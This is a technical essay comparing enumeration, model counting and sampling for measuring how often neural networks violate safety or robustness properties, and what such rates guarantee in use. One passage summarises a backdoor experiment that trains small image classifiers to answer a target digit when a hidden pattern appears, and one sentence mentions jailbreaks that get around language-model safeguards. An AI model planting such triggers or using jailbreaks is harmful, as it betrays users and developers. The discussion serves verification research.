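Enumerating the inputs for the 960 robustness formulas used to benchmark later counters would take about 9.5 billion network runs, which one core would complete in under three hours. ApproxMC-BNN, the fastest approximate counter, spent about 45 hours on the 868 formulas it finished. Enumeration also gives exact counts, so it shows with certainty that a network with 561 violating inputs has fewer than one with 789.

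VerQ2, the symbolic-execution tool for 8-bit networks, seems to have a much stronger case against enumeration. Downing and colleagues report that it took an average of 56 seconds on the 114 Parkinson's regions it proved free of violations, compared with an estimated 80,821 seconds for enumeration. They did not run the enumeration to the end, but multiplied the average time per input by the number of inputs.

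The three regions whose sizes they list contain between 3.0 and 3.9 billion inputs, so their program must have tried roughly 40,000 inputs per second. Jia and Rinard's smaller network ran at 2.2 million inputs per second, though it has five times as many weights and biases as the largest Parkinson's network. At that speed, enumerating a region of 3.4 billion inputs takes 25 minutes, and VerQ2's advantage falls from a factor of about 1,450 to about 27. The largest listed region would take 29 minutes, and VerQ2 did not get an exact count there within its 30-minute limit.

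Enumeration also avoids several errors that a certificate cannot catch. Jia and Rinard point out that one can enumerate on the deployed program itself, which rules out encoder errors and differences in arithmetic. However, their method changes the deployed system, which must round its inputs too. Their larger network agreed with the original table of advisories on 98.54% of entries, and the rounding added about 2% to the running time.

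Enumeration can also answer questions about a sequence of decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice can collide. They started from states in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they listed the rounded states that could have come just before and ran the network on each to check whether it would give the command that leads to the collision. Some chains of states reached back to the edge of the system's operating range. With a finer grid, Bak and Tran also found collisions in the original system, without any rounding.

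This depends on having few inputs, because each additional free bit doubles the work. The region for the sensitive-feature questions has up to 2⁶⁶ inputs, which would take 2.3 million years to enumerate at a million per second. The trigger regions, with 2⁹⁶ inputs, are a billion times larger.

### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a program draws N inputs uniformly and independently from a region, and none of them violates the property. If the true violation rate is p, this happens with probability

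(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN)

For p = 3/N, the right-hand side is e⁻³, or about 5%. So if N samples contain no violation, the rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. For a million samples, that bound is three in a million, however large the region is.

The same argument works for any confidence level. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give the bound n ≥ ln δ / ln R, where n is the number of clean samples needed to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that at least a share R of the region has the desired output. For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.001, n must be at least 1,379.

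Estimating a violation rate takes more samples than bounding it. If the true rate is p, the number of violations in N random samples has mean pN and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), so for small p the relative error is about 1/√(pN). Getting within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence takes about 384 · (1 − p)/p samples.

| Violation rate | Samples for an error of 10% | Time at a million per second |
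|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,500 | 3.5 milliseconds |
| 0.1% | 384,000 | 0.4 seconds |
| One in a million | 384 million | 6.4 minutes |
| One in a billion | 384 billion | 4.4 days |
| One in a trillion | 384 trillion | 12 years |

The program does not have to know the rate in advance, since it can keep sampling until it has seen about 400 violations.

In the robustness experiments of Baluta and colleagues, average violation rates ranged from 10% to 39%. If the true rate is 11.1%, a random sample of only 31 images gives an estimate within a factor of 1.8 about 82% of the time, slightly better than the 80% that NPAQ's default settings guarantee.

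The questions about sensitive features are a better test because enumeration is impossible for them. At ε = 0.1, NPAQ took 8.79 hours to count the records for which changing marital status raises the predicted income. The count was about 9.6 × 10¹⁶, which is at least 0.13% of the region. The shares were at least 0.6% for race and 2% for gender. By a standard Chernoff bound, about 530,000 random records give an equally strong guarantee for marital status. Each record needs two runs of the network, so the estimate takes about a second.

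### Provero's threshold test

Often an engineer only needs to know whether the rate is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces Provero, a sampling tool for this question. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the rate p is at most θ, Provero returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least the same probability. Between the two values, either answer is acceptable.

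One could simply estimate p to within η/2 and compare it with the threshold. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes 55 million samples, which is wasteful if the true rate is 0.3. Provero instead uses a test that distinguishes p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂ for two chosen rates. The number of samples it needs is

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

The program draws N inputs and compares the share of violations with a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂. The cost depends mostly on the gap. With δ = 0.01, distinguishing 0.05 from 0.1 takes about 1,280 samples, and distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes 4.6 million. Provero therefore starts with the widest gaps:

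1. Test 0 against θ. If the share of violations is below the cut-off, answer "yes".
2. Test θ + η against 1. If the share is above the cut-off, answer "no".
3. Halve both gaps, keeping the ends at θ and θ + η fixed, and repeat.
4. When both gaps have shrunk to η, test θ against θ + η directly.

Each test gets an equal part of δ, so the chance that any of them is wrong stays below δ. In the example with a true rate of 0.3, Provero needs 4,246 samples.

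Baluta, Chua and colleagues ran Provero on 38 networks with between 3,000 and about 50 million hidden units. NPAQ could not handle any of them because it accepts only binarized networks. Provero reached an answer in more than 95% of cases. For VGG16, a large image classifier, it used about 658,000 samples per image at θ = η = 0.001. Each sample took 3 milliseconds on a GPU, so each image took about 33 minutes.

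They also looked for the largest change to an image at which Provero still certified a rate below 0.1%. Across networks, the size of this change had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest change a standard gradient-based attack needed to fool the network.

### VerQ2 against sampling

Downing and colleagues compared VerQ2 with sampling in two ways, both of which make sampling look weaker than it is. In one, they ran a random sampler on each region for as long as VerQ2 had taken. VerQ2 did better, even when they left out the regions without violations. But they scored the sampler by dividing the number of violations it found by the size of the whole region. If the sampler tries 45 million of 3.9 billion inputs and 10% of those are violations, it scores 0.12%, although the obvious estimate of the region's violation rate is 10%.

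In the other comparison, they reimplemented Provero and searched for the tightest threshold it could certify, with η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. In the 119 regions where VerQ2 had an exact answer, Provero used its full 30 minutes and narrowed the robustness only to a range 0.00195 wide. Plain sampling at 40,000 inputs per second would draw 72 million samples in that time. If none were violations, the violation rate would be below 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ with 99% confidence, a range about 30,000 times narrower.

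Provero may have done poorly because its search ran on the share of robust inputs, as the reported ranges suggest, instead of the violation rate. Downing and colleagues report the robust share, which is close to 1 in these regions, and Provero's bounds are loose for rates near 1. By the formula for N, distinguishing robust shares of 0.998 and 0.999 takes about 46 million samples, while distinguishing the equivalent violation rates of 0.002 and 0.001 takes about 64,000.

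In the 41 regions that VerQ2 could not finish, Provero's upper bound on robustness averaged 0.056 lower than VerQ2's. The violation rate there must therefore average at least 5.6%, apart from the small chance that Provero is wrong. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate a rate of that size.

### Where counting still wins

The strongest case for VerQ2 is the region with 374 violations among 2.95 billion inputs. VerQ2 took 73 seconds on average for the five regions where it found an exact, nonzero count. Even at 2.2 million inputs per second, a sampler would find about 21 of the 374 violations in that time, which leaves an error of roughly 40%. Full enumeration at that rate would take 22 minutes.

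Decision diagrams have a larger advantage on some networks and none on others. The table compares BDD4BNN's average times with enumeration at a million images per second.

| Network | Flips | Images | BDD4BNN | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels, one layer of 100 | 4 | 4.1 million | 653 s | 4 s |
| 100 pixels, one layer of 100 | 5 | 79 million | 17,399 s | 79 s |
| 784 pixels, four layers of 50 | 3 | 80 million | 13 s | 80 s |
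| 784 pixels, four layers of 50 | 4 | 15.7 billion | 17 s | 4.4 hours |
| 784 pixels, four layers of 50 | 5 | 2.45 trillion | 403 s | 28 days |

On the 100-pixel network, enumeration is more than a hundred times faster. On the 784-pixel network at five flips, enumeration is infeasible, and sampling does not replace an exact count. If a sampler ran for 403 seconds and found no violations, the region could still contain about 18,000 violating images. If a region has no violations, though, a yes/no verifier gives the same answer as an exact count.

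This leaves counting useful for large regions with rare violations. An approximate counter should do well on these because its running time hardly depends on the violation rate p, while a sampler's is proportional to 1/p. If one in a trillion of 2⁹⁶ inputs violated the property, a sampler would need 12 years to estimate the count to within 10%. The robustness and sensitive-feature counts that Baluta and colleagues published do not test this advantage, because violations were common in both.

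Enumeration is better for regions of up to about ten billion inputs, and sampling is better for larger regions where the violation rate is above about one in a million. Faster hardware extends the range of both methods.

### Networks with real-valued inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* counts violations in networks with real-valued inputs by dividing each input range into small steps and counting the grid points that violate the property. Its running example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1. Steps of 0.01 give 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7%) violate the property.

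The exact method, which halves the region until a verifier finds each piece entirely safe or entirely in violation, took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Enumerating a grid with steps of 0.001 would take about a second. With five inputs, the exact method ran out of time after 24 hours, while enumerating the 10.5 billion points of a grid with steps of 0.01 would take about three hours.

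The approximate version, CountingProVe, is related to counting with parity constraints, but it halves the region by position:

1. Sample some violating points and split the region at their median along one input, so that each side has about half of them.
2. Keep one side, chosen by a coin flip.
3. Repeat until the exact method can finish the remaining piece in a fraction of a second.
4. After s splits, multiply the count in the last piece by 2ˢ and divide by a safety factor of 2^β.
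5. Run the whole procedure t times and keep the lowest result.

A given violating point survives s coin flips with probability 1/2ˢ, so the average estimate is the true count divided by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the count with probability less than 2^(−β), and all t runs overestimate it with probability less than 2^(−βt). For β = 0.02 and t = 350 this is 0.8%, so the lowest result is a lower bound with more than 99% confidence. Applying the same method to the points that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the number of violations.

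The resulting ranges for the violation rate were about three to five percentage points wide, and each took between 34 minutes and five hours to compute. For one ACAS Xu network, the rate was between 2.35% and 5.22%. Random sampling gives the same kind of guarantee with much less computation. About 7,400 samples are enough for a range three percentage points wide at 99% confidence, whatever the violation rate.

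Sampling alone does not show where the violations are, and recent work concentrates on locating them. RF-ProVe, published by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues in 2025, labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them. It then trains many shallow decision trees, which cut the region into boxes. A box is a candidate if all the samples in it have the output in question. RF-ProVe then draws more samples from inside the box, 1,379 at the settings above, and keeps the box only if they all have that output too.

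On the Dubinsrejoin task, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the target set with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP, a method whose boxes come with proofs, reached 79% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds. About 0.3% of the volume of RF-ProVe's boxes was wrong, within its limit of 0.5%. That limit holds with 99.9% confidence for a single box, so the chance that at least one of the 136 exceeds it could be 13%. On a small aircraft benchmark, RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds and an exact method took more than 6,000.

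Two papers use similar ideas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when the inputs follow a given distribution. They sample near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and divide that region with regression trees. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a training method that finds likely failure regions with decision trees, draws counterexamples from those regions and fine-tunes the network on them. It approximates the regions because finding them exactly is #P-hard.

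### The distance to current language models

*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes exact verification as intractable for language models, which it says have millions or billions of parameters. A model with one billion parameters is about 20,000 times as large as the largest binarized network in the published counting benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless end their 2025 paper hoping that their framework will lead to certified results for large binarized vision and language models. Their solver, which keeps formulas small by treating each neuron as a single constraint, settled every yes/no question in the benchmark. They say an earlier solver of this kind handled yes/no questions on networks with thousands of neurons, so larger networks are a reasonable goal for such questions.

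Their results give much less support for counting. They used the same networks as Baluta and colleagues had in 2019, and their counter still failed on 92 of the 960 formulas. Smaller formulas do not remove the main difficulty, which is that each neuron in a wide layer depends on every input. Language models add another difficulty because attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, multiplies activations by other activations. Neurons in the benchmark have constant weights, and the native constraint does not cover products of activations.

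Sampling does not have this problem, because its running time grows only in proportion to the time for one run of the network. If a run takes 3 milliseconds, as it did for the largest image classifiers in the Provero experiments, 100,000 samples take five minutes. If none violates the property, the violation rate is below 0.003% with 95% confidence.

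## What a violation rate does and does not guarantee

Suppose a counter finds that a network violates a property on a share p of an input region. To conclude that the system containing the network is safe enough, one needs further premises:

1. The system meets the inputs in the region about equally often.
2. Violating inputs turn up by chance, because nobody is looking for them.
3. The rate p is low enough for the number of times the system will run.
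4. If an engineer is choosing between two networks, the one with the lower rate is the better one.

A counter cannot check any of these, because they depend on how people will use the network.

### Equal weight for every input

A plain count gives every bit string in the region the same weight, so over a large region the violation rate can be very different from the failure rate in actual use. For example, a network that takes black-and-white images of 100 pixels might fail on every image with at most 24 white pixels. Its violation rate over all 2¹⁰⁰ images is only about 9 × 10⁻⁸, because a random image has about 50 white pixels. But if handwritten digits have about 20 white pixels each, the network fails on every digit.

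If the count is zero, the network never violates the property in the region, however often each input occurs. For any other count, bounding the probability of a violation in use requires a limit on how uneven the real distribution is. If no input is more than M times as likely in use as it would be if all inputs were equally likely, the probability of a violation is at most M · p, where p is the fraction of inputs that violate the property. In the Parkinson's region with 374 misclassified inputs out of 2.95 billion, M = 1,000 gives a bound of about 1.3 in 10,000.

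The trigger experiment of Baluta and colleagues shows how much a count can differ from results on real inputs. They trained 20 networks, one for each combination of four architectures and five target digits, to return the target digit whenever a small pattern appears in the image. They saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 passes over the training data, giving 60 snapshots. Among test images with the pattern, they measured the share that each snapshot classified as the target digit. They then used NPAQ to estimate the same share over all 2⁹⁶ images that contain the pattern.

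| Hidden layers | Target digit | Passes | Test images with the pattern | All images with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 74.20% | 70.31% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 77.70% | 0.19% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 4 | 30 | 82.47% | 0.82% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 11.96% | 25.39% |

An attacker choosing the best of the three snapshots would pick the same one by either measure for only 10 of the 20 networks. If the two measures were unrelated, they would agree on about a third of the networks, and they would agree on 10 or more of the 20 about 9% of the time. One of the 10 agreements was automatic because NPAQ timed out on the other two snapshots.

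Attackers add their pattern to real images, so the test images represent the threat better than the counted inputs do. The counts also lack a baseline, because Baluta and colleagues did not count the same inputs for the networks before the attack. Some of the 25.39% in the last row may therefore not be caused by the pattern.

### Records that belong to nobody

Their fairness study has a similar weakness. The researchers encoded census records in 66 bits and trained four networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ estimated how often the prediction changes when only one of marital status, gender or race changes. Across the 12 combinations of network and feature, the prediction changed for about 19% of records on average. The table shows the results for changing gender from female to male.

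| Hidden layers | Same prediction | Higher income for the man | Lower income for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.17% | 9.13% | 2.07% |
| 50, 20 | 74.94% | 18.69% | 6.58% |
| 100, 50 | 80.04% | 9.34% | 12.11% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 83.86% | 5.84% | 10.19% |

Two networks favour men and two favour women, although all four were trained on the same data. Counting error could explain the third row, where the two shares are close, but not the contrast between the other rows taken together. A more likely cause is that the dataset's 48,842 people cover fewer than one in a trillion of the possible records, and training does little to determine a network's output on the rest.

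The paper's table and text disagree about marital status. In the table, changing "married" to "divorced" lowers the predicted income more often than it raises it for all four networks, but the text gives the opposite direction.

Many of the counted records could not describe anyone. The census data records each person's place in the household, such as "husband" or "wife", so changing only the gender can produce a man listed as a wife. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that ignoring such constraints can make a fair rule look unfair, or the reverse.

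In their example of a fair rule, an employee gets a bonus if "male and goals met" or "female and goals met" is true, with separate bits for male and female. If someone who met their goals is recorded as neither, changing only the male bit changes the answer, which would be counted as bias. If exactly one of the two bits must be true, the rule reduces to "goals met".

The unfair rule is used by an adoption agency and takes three bits, which record whether the child and the first parent are of the same race, whether the child and the second parent are, and whether the two parents are. The agency approves if the first two bits are both true, or if both are false and the third is true. Flipping the third bit changes the decision for one of the four settings of the first two, so its influence appears to be 25%. But only five of the eight records are possible, because if any two bits are true,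 the third must be true as well. On those five, the agency approves exactly the couples of the same race.

An encoder can exclude impossible records by adding clauses, as Baluta and colleagues did for the three unused codes for race, but excluding every impossible record requires knowing all the constraints and writing them down.

### Weighted counting

Weighted model counting does not assume that all inputs are equally likely. Each variable has a weight for "true" and a weight for "false", and each satisfying assignment contributes the product of the weights of its values. If each variable's two weights are probabilities that add up to 1, the sum of these products is the probability that an input drawn at random with those probabilities satisfies the formula.

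For the neuron x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, four of the eight inputs are models, so the plain rate is 50%. If each input is true with probability 0.9, the weighted count is

3 · 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

Weighted counting on a decision diagram takes no more work than an ordinary count. The program works from the bottom up. At each node, it multiplies the value at the end of each edge by that edge's probability and adds the two results. A counter without weights can get the same answer by using extra input bits. For example, to make a pixel white with probability 3/4, the encoder defines it as the OR of two new free bits, and the counter counts over those bits instead. Baluta and colleagues mention weighted counting as future work.

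Weighting each input by its probability works well for random noise. Suppose each of 100 pixels flips independently with probability 1%. Exactly five pixels then flip about 0.3% of the time, but 95% of the images in a Hamming ball of radius 5 have exactly five flips. The unweighted violation rate for that ball therefore mostly describes a number of flips that almost never occurs. Weighting each image by the product of 0.01 for each flipped pixel and 0.99 for each unflipped one corrects this. One can also count the violations separately at each distance and average the violation rates, using the binomial probabilities of the distances as weights.

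Giving each variable its own weight treats the variables as independent. An encoder can express a correlation by adding variables. If b is true with probability 0.9 when a is true and 0.2 otherwise, the encoder adds independent bits c and d, which are true with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and defines b as (a AND c) OR (NOT a AND d). This is manageable for a table with a dozen attributes. For images, the probabilities would have to come from a model that generates realistic images, and the formula would have to include that model as well as the classifier.

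Correlations between attributes can reverse a verdict. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) uses a tool called FairSquare to check whether the ratio between two groups' selection rates stays above 0.85 under a given population model. Across 39 problems, every program that received a verdict was fair when the attributes were independent, but many were unfair when they were correlated, including several decision trees that never read a person's sex. If sex is independent of everything else, a tree that ignores it must treat the sexes alike, so in that case the "fair" verdict follows from the population model alone.

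### Operational profiles

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a program meets in use its operational profile. Given a profile, one can split the input space into cells and compute the probability that the next input causes a failure:

P(failure) = sum over all cells of P(cell) · (violation rate in the cell)

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) proposes a reliability model of this kind, which combines a profile with evidence about robustness. A counter could supply the violation rate in each cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to testing in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, arguing that testing without the profile wastes much of its effort on adversarial inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in use.

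The best argument for equal weights is that nobody knows the profile before deployment, and it can change afterwards. Equal weights are also a reasonable model of disturbances that nobody can predict in detail, inside a small ball around a real image. The profile then only has to describe the centres of the balls, and a sample of real images may do that well enough.

Weighting all inputs equally can be misleading on a larger region, as an experiment with learned game players shows. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained 25 agents to cross a grid without moving into an obstacle. Each agent took about 120,000 actions in testing without colliding. The researchers then used a verifier to measure the share of the input region in which an agent moves towards an obstacle right next to it. This share is measured by volume because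 the inputs are real numbers.

For the five random starting points that the researchers report, the share was between 0.05% and 0.09%. If the states the agents visited had covered the region evenly, we would expect at least 60 collisions in 120,000 actions. Even if only a tenth of the actions took place next to an obstacle, we would expect six, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.25%. The agents were therefore rarely or never in the states where they fail. When the researchers started the agents close to such states, the agents collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of cases.

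### Text as the extreme case

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A violation rate that weights all these prompts equally would mostly describe how a language model responds to gibberish. Researchers who estimate rare outputs of language models therefore start by choosing a distribution of inputs.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton try to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a fixed distribution. Random sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in both cases the sample almost always contains no such output.

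In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate the probability that a small model picks a particular token as its next one, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their method scores each internal state of the model by how close that token is to being the top choice. It keeps the states above a threshold, generates new states around them, raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares of states kept in each round, so eight rounds that each keep a tenth of the states give 10⁻⁸.

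These estimates have no equivalent of a model counter's (ε, δ) guarantee. The method draws internal states from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones, and any mismatch between the two distorts the result. Parulekar and Liu found that their method did better on one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. An older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when missing a real failure was much worse, as it is in a safety claim.

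A violation rate is valid only for the input distribution it was calculated for. Parulekar and Liu point out that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, shift that distribution and can make a rare output much more common.

### When someone looks for the violating input

An attacker can search for a violating input instead of waiting for one to occur by chance, and needs only one because it can be reused. In the Parkinson's region with 374 violations, random guessing at 2.2 million inputs per second, the speed that Jia and Rinard measured for their smaller network, would find a violation in about four seconds on average. For binarized networks, a solver can do the search, and the one that Yang and colleagues built settled every benchmark formula within 75 seconds.

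As the violation rate falls, the distance from a typical input to the nearest violation grows only slowly. Let V be the set of violating inputs among all n-bit strings, and let the violation rate p be the fraction of strings in V. For a uniformly random string x, let D be the fewest bit flips that turn x into a member of V. The bits of x are independent, and changing one of them changes D by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality the probability that D falls t or more below its mean m is at most e^(−2t²/n).

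Strings in V have D = 0, which is m below the mean, and their share is p. Setting t = m gives

p ≤ e^(−2m²/n), and therefore m ≤ √(n · ln(1/p) / 2)

The table shows this upper limit on the average distance, in flipped bits.

| Share of violating inputs | 100 bits | 784 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.2 | 42.5 | 1,517 |
| One in 10,000 | 21.5 | 60.1 | 2,146 |
| One in 10 million | 28.4 | 79.5 | 2,839 |
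| One in a trillion | 37.2 | 104.1 | 3,717 |

Cutting the rate from 1% to one in 10 million, a factor of 100,000, less than doubles the limit on the distance. The limit grows with the square root of the number of input bits, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the input as the input gets larger. At a rate of one in 10 million, it is 28% of the bits for a 100-bit input and 0.28% for a million-bit input.

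Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved bounds of this kind for uniformly random bits. They used an older theorem that a Hamming ball has the fewest neighbours of any set of its size. The 100-pixel images with at most 24 white pixels form such a ball around the all-black image. A typical random image is about 26 flips away from the ball, close to the limit of 28. For large n and an error rate of 1%, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that 1.17√n flips are enough to turn half of all inputs into errors, and 2.34√n are enough for 99%.

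*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to all distributions in which the parts of the input are independent. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for such distributions, an attacker can find the nearby violating input in polynomial time.

None of this proves that a real image lies close to a violation. The bits of a digit image are not independent, and Diochnos and colleagues write that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. The distances are also large relative to small images, since 80 flips would change a tenth of a 784-pixel image. The bounds are therefore consistent with BDD4BNN's result that eight of ten such images had no violating input within six flips.

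Proponents of counting answer that violating inputs nearly always exist, so knowing that one exists is uninformative. They are right about the whole input space, because any network with a noticeable error rate has violations near most random inputs. But this does not help a defender, because an attacker needs only one violating input, and the count affects how hard it is to find only indirectly.

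Whether a violation rate is the right measure therefore depends on whether there is an attacker. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, links worst-case robustness to security and violation rates to safety. Zhao argues that in a benign environment it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, and often unnecessary to demand zero risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related case for allowing a small proportion of misclassified perturbations in training, as a compromise between ordinary training, which gives accurate but brittle networks, and worst-case training, which gives robust but overly cautious ones.

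A network with a low violation rate can still be almost entirely vulnerable to attack. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), earlier work had shown that training on randomly perturbed inputs lowers the violation rate but leaves worst-case robustness near zero. The two measures can also move together, as they did in the Provero experiments. When the concern is an attacker, the largest perturbation radius with zero violations is more useful than the rate, and BDD4BNN can compute it for small networks.

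### From a rate per input to failures in use

Assume now that there is no attacker and that p really is the probability of a violation each time the system runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one violation in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

For p = 10⁻⁷, this gives:

| Runs | Expected violations | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
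| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A million devices that each run the network 100 times make 100 million runs, the number in the last row. To keep the probability of any violation in those runs below 1%, p would have to be at most about 10⁻¹⁰.

Zhao distinguishes systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from systems that run continuously, such as flight control. Safety standards limit the probability of failure per demand for the first kind and the number of failures per hour for the second. At the strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, an on-demand function must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, and a continuous one must fail dangerously fewer than 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

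A rate of p = 10⁻⁷ is a thousandth of the on-demand limit, but it is far too high for a camera that classifies ten images per second. The network makes 36,000 decisions an hour, which gives 0.0036 violations per hour, or about one every 12 days. If every violation were dangerous, this would be 360,000 times the hourly limit, and p would have to fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ to meet it.

The strongest reason to count exactly is that it can detect very low violation rates. There are 2.45 trillion images within five flips of a 784-pixel image, so a single violating input in that ball is a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³. BDD4BNN can detect it, while a sampler would need more than ten trillion inputs without a violation to rule out a rate that low. But the result covers only that ball, and a claim about the camera requires the rate for all the images it will see.

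The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Consecutive images from a camera are nearly identical, so violations come in streaks. If an average streak lasts 100 images, 100 million images with p = 10⁻⁷ contain only 0.1 streaks on average, and the probability of at least one violation falls from 99.995% to about 9.5%. But at ten images per second, an average streak lasts ten seconds, which may be long enough for a car to act on it.

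Corsi and colleagues trained networks to steer a robot around obstacles and found that violations clustered strongly. Five of these networks collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started near a violating input.

A violation also need not cause an accident. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, which may have backups, fail-safe modes and human oversight that tests of the network leave out. Suppose a second classifier checks the first, and each has a violation rate of 10⁻⁷. If their errors were independent, both would fail together on about one in 10¹⁴ inputs. If they share even 1% of their errors, for example because both receive images through the same dirty lens, the joint rate is about 10⁻⁹.

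Some evidence suggests that separately trained networks fail on different inputs. Corsi and colleagues started four steering networks near inputs on which another had violated the property. The four collided in 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as usual. This supports using a second network as a check, at least on that task.

Zhang and colleagues write that quantitative guarantees are essential for certifying the vision components of self-driving cars against safety standards. A violation rate can contribute to such a certificate, but the evidence for a car also has to cover the operational profile, the number of decisions per hour and the rest of the system. According to Zhao, combining all this rigorously into a claim about the whole system is an open research question.

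### Ranking networks by one number

The two Parkinson's networks of Downing and colleagues show why a single violation rate is not enough to choose between networks. Network A had the lower rate in the example region (1.1% against 25.1%), but network B had the lower average over 11 regions (4.6% against 9.6%) and the higher test accuracy (89.47% against 84.21%). The counts are exact, so counting error does not explain why the two violation-rate rankings differ.

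Even A's average depends heavily on one region. Its worst region, with a rate of 57.3%, contributes 5.2 of the 9.6 percentage points. Without that region, A's average over the other ten is 4.8%. B's average over the same ten regions is between 2.6% and 5.1%, depending on its rate in the omitted region. The difference in accuracy is also weak evidence, because the two percentages correspond to 16 and 17 correct answers out of 19.

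The average violation rate over the 11 regions is the probability of a violation only when inputs are chosen by first picking a region at random and then picking an input from it. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that averages across test cases are easy to compute but may not correspond to any well-defined probability. It also discusses the probability that the violation rate around an input exceeds some limit. Zhao lists measures that focus on the worst cases, such as conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

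Violation rates do reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. Corsi and colleagues compared steering networks of different sizes that had all passed the same performance threshold. The average violation rate rose from 1.69% for networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to 4.59% for those with six layers of 256. Among networks of the same size, though, the rate was a poor guide to how often the robot crashed:

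| Steering network | Violation rate | Collisions in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.36, and with only five networks it could easily be due to chance.

For the Parkinson's networks, one can work out how much the choice depends on the operational profile. Suppose the example region is one of the 11 and the other ten are equally common in use. A's average rate on those ten is 10.4%, and B's is 2.6%. If a share w of all inputs comes from the example region, A has fewer violations overall when

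1.1% · w + 10.4% · (1 − w) < 25.1% · w + 2.6% · (1 − w)

This holds when w is above about 25%, so A is the better network if patients like the one in the example make up more than about a quarter of all cases. Otherwise, B is better.
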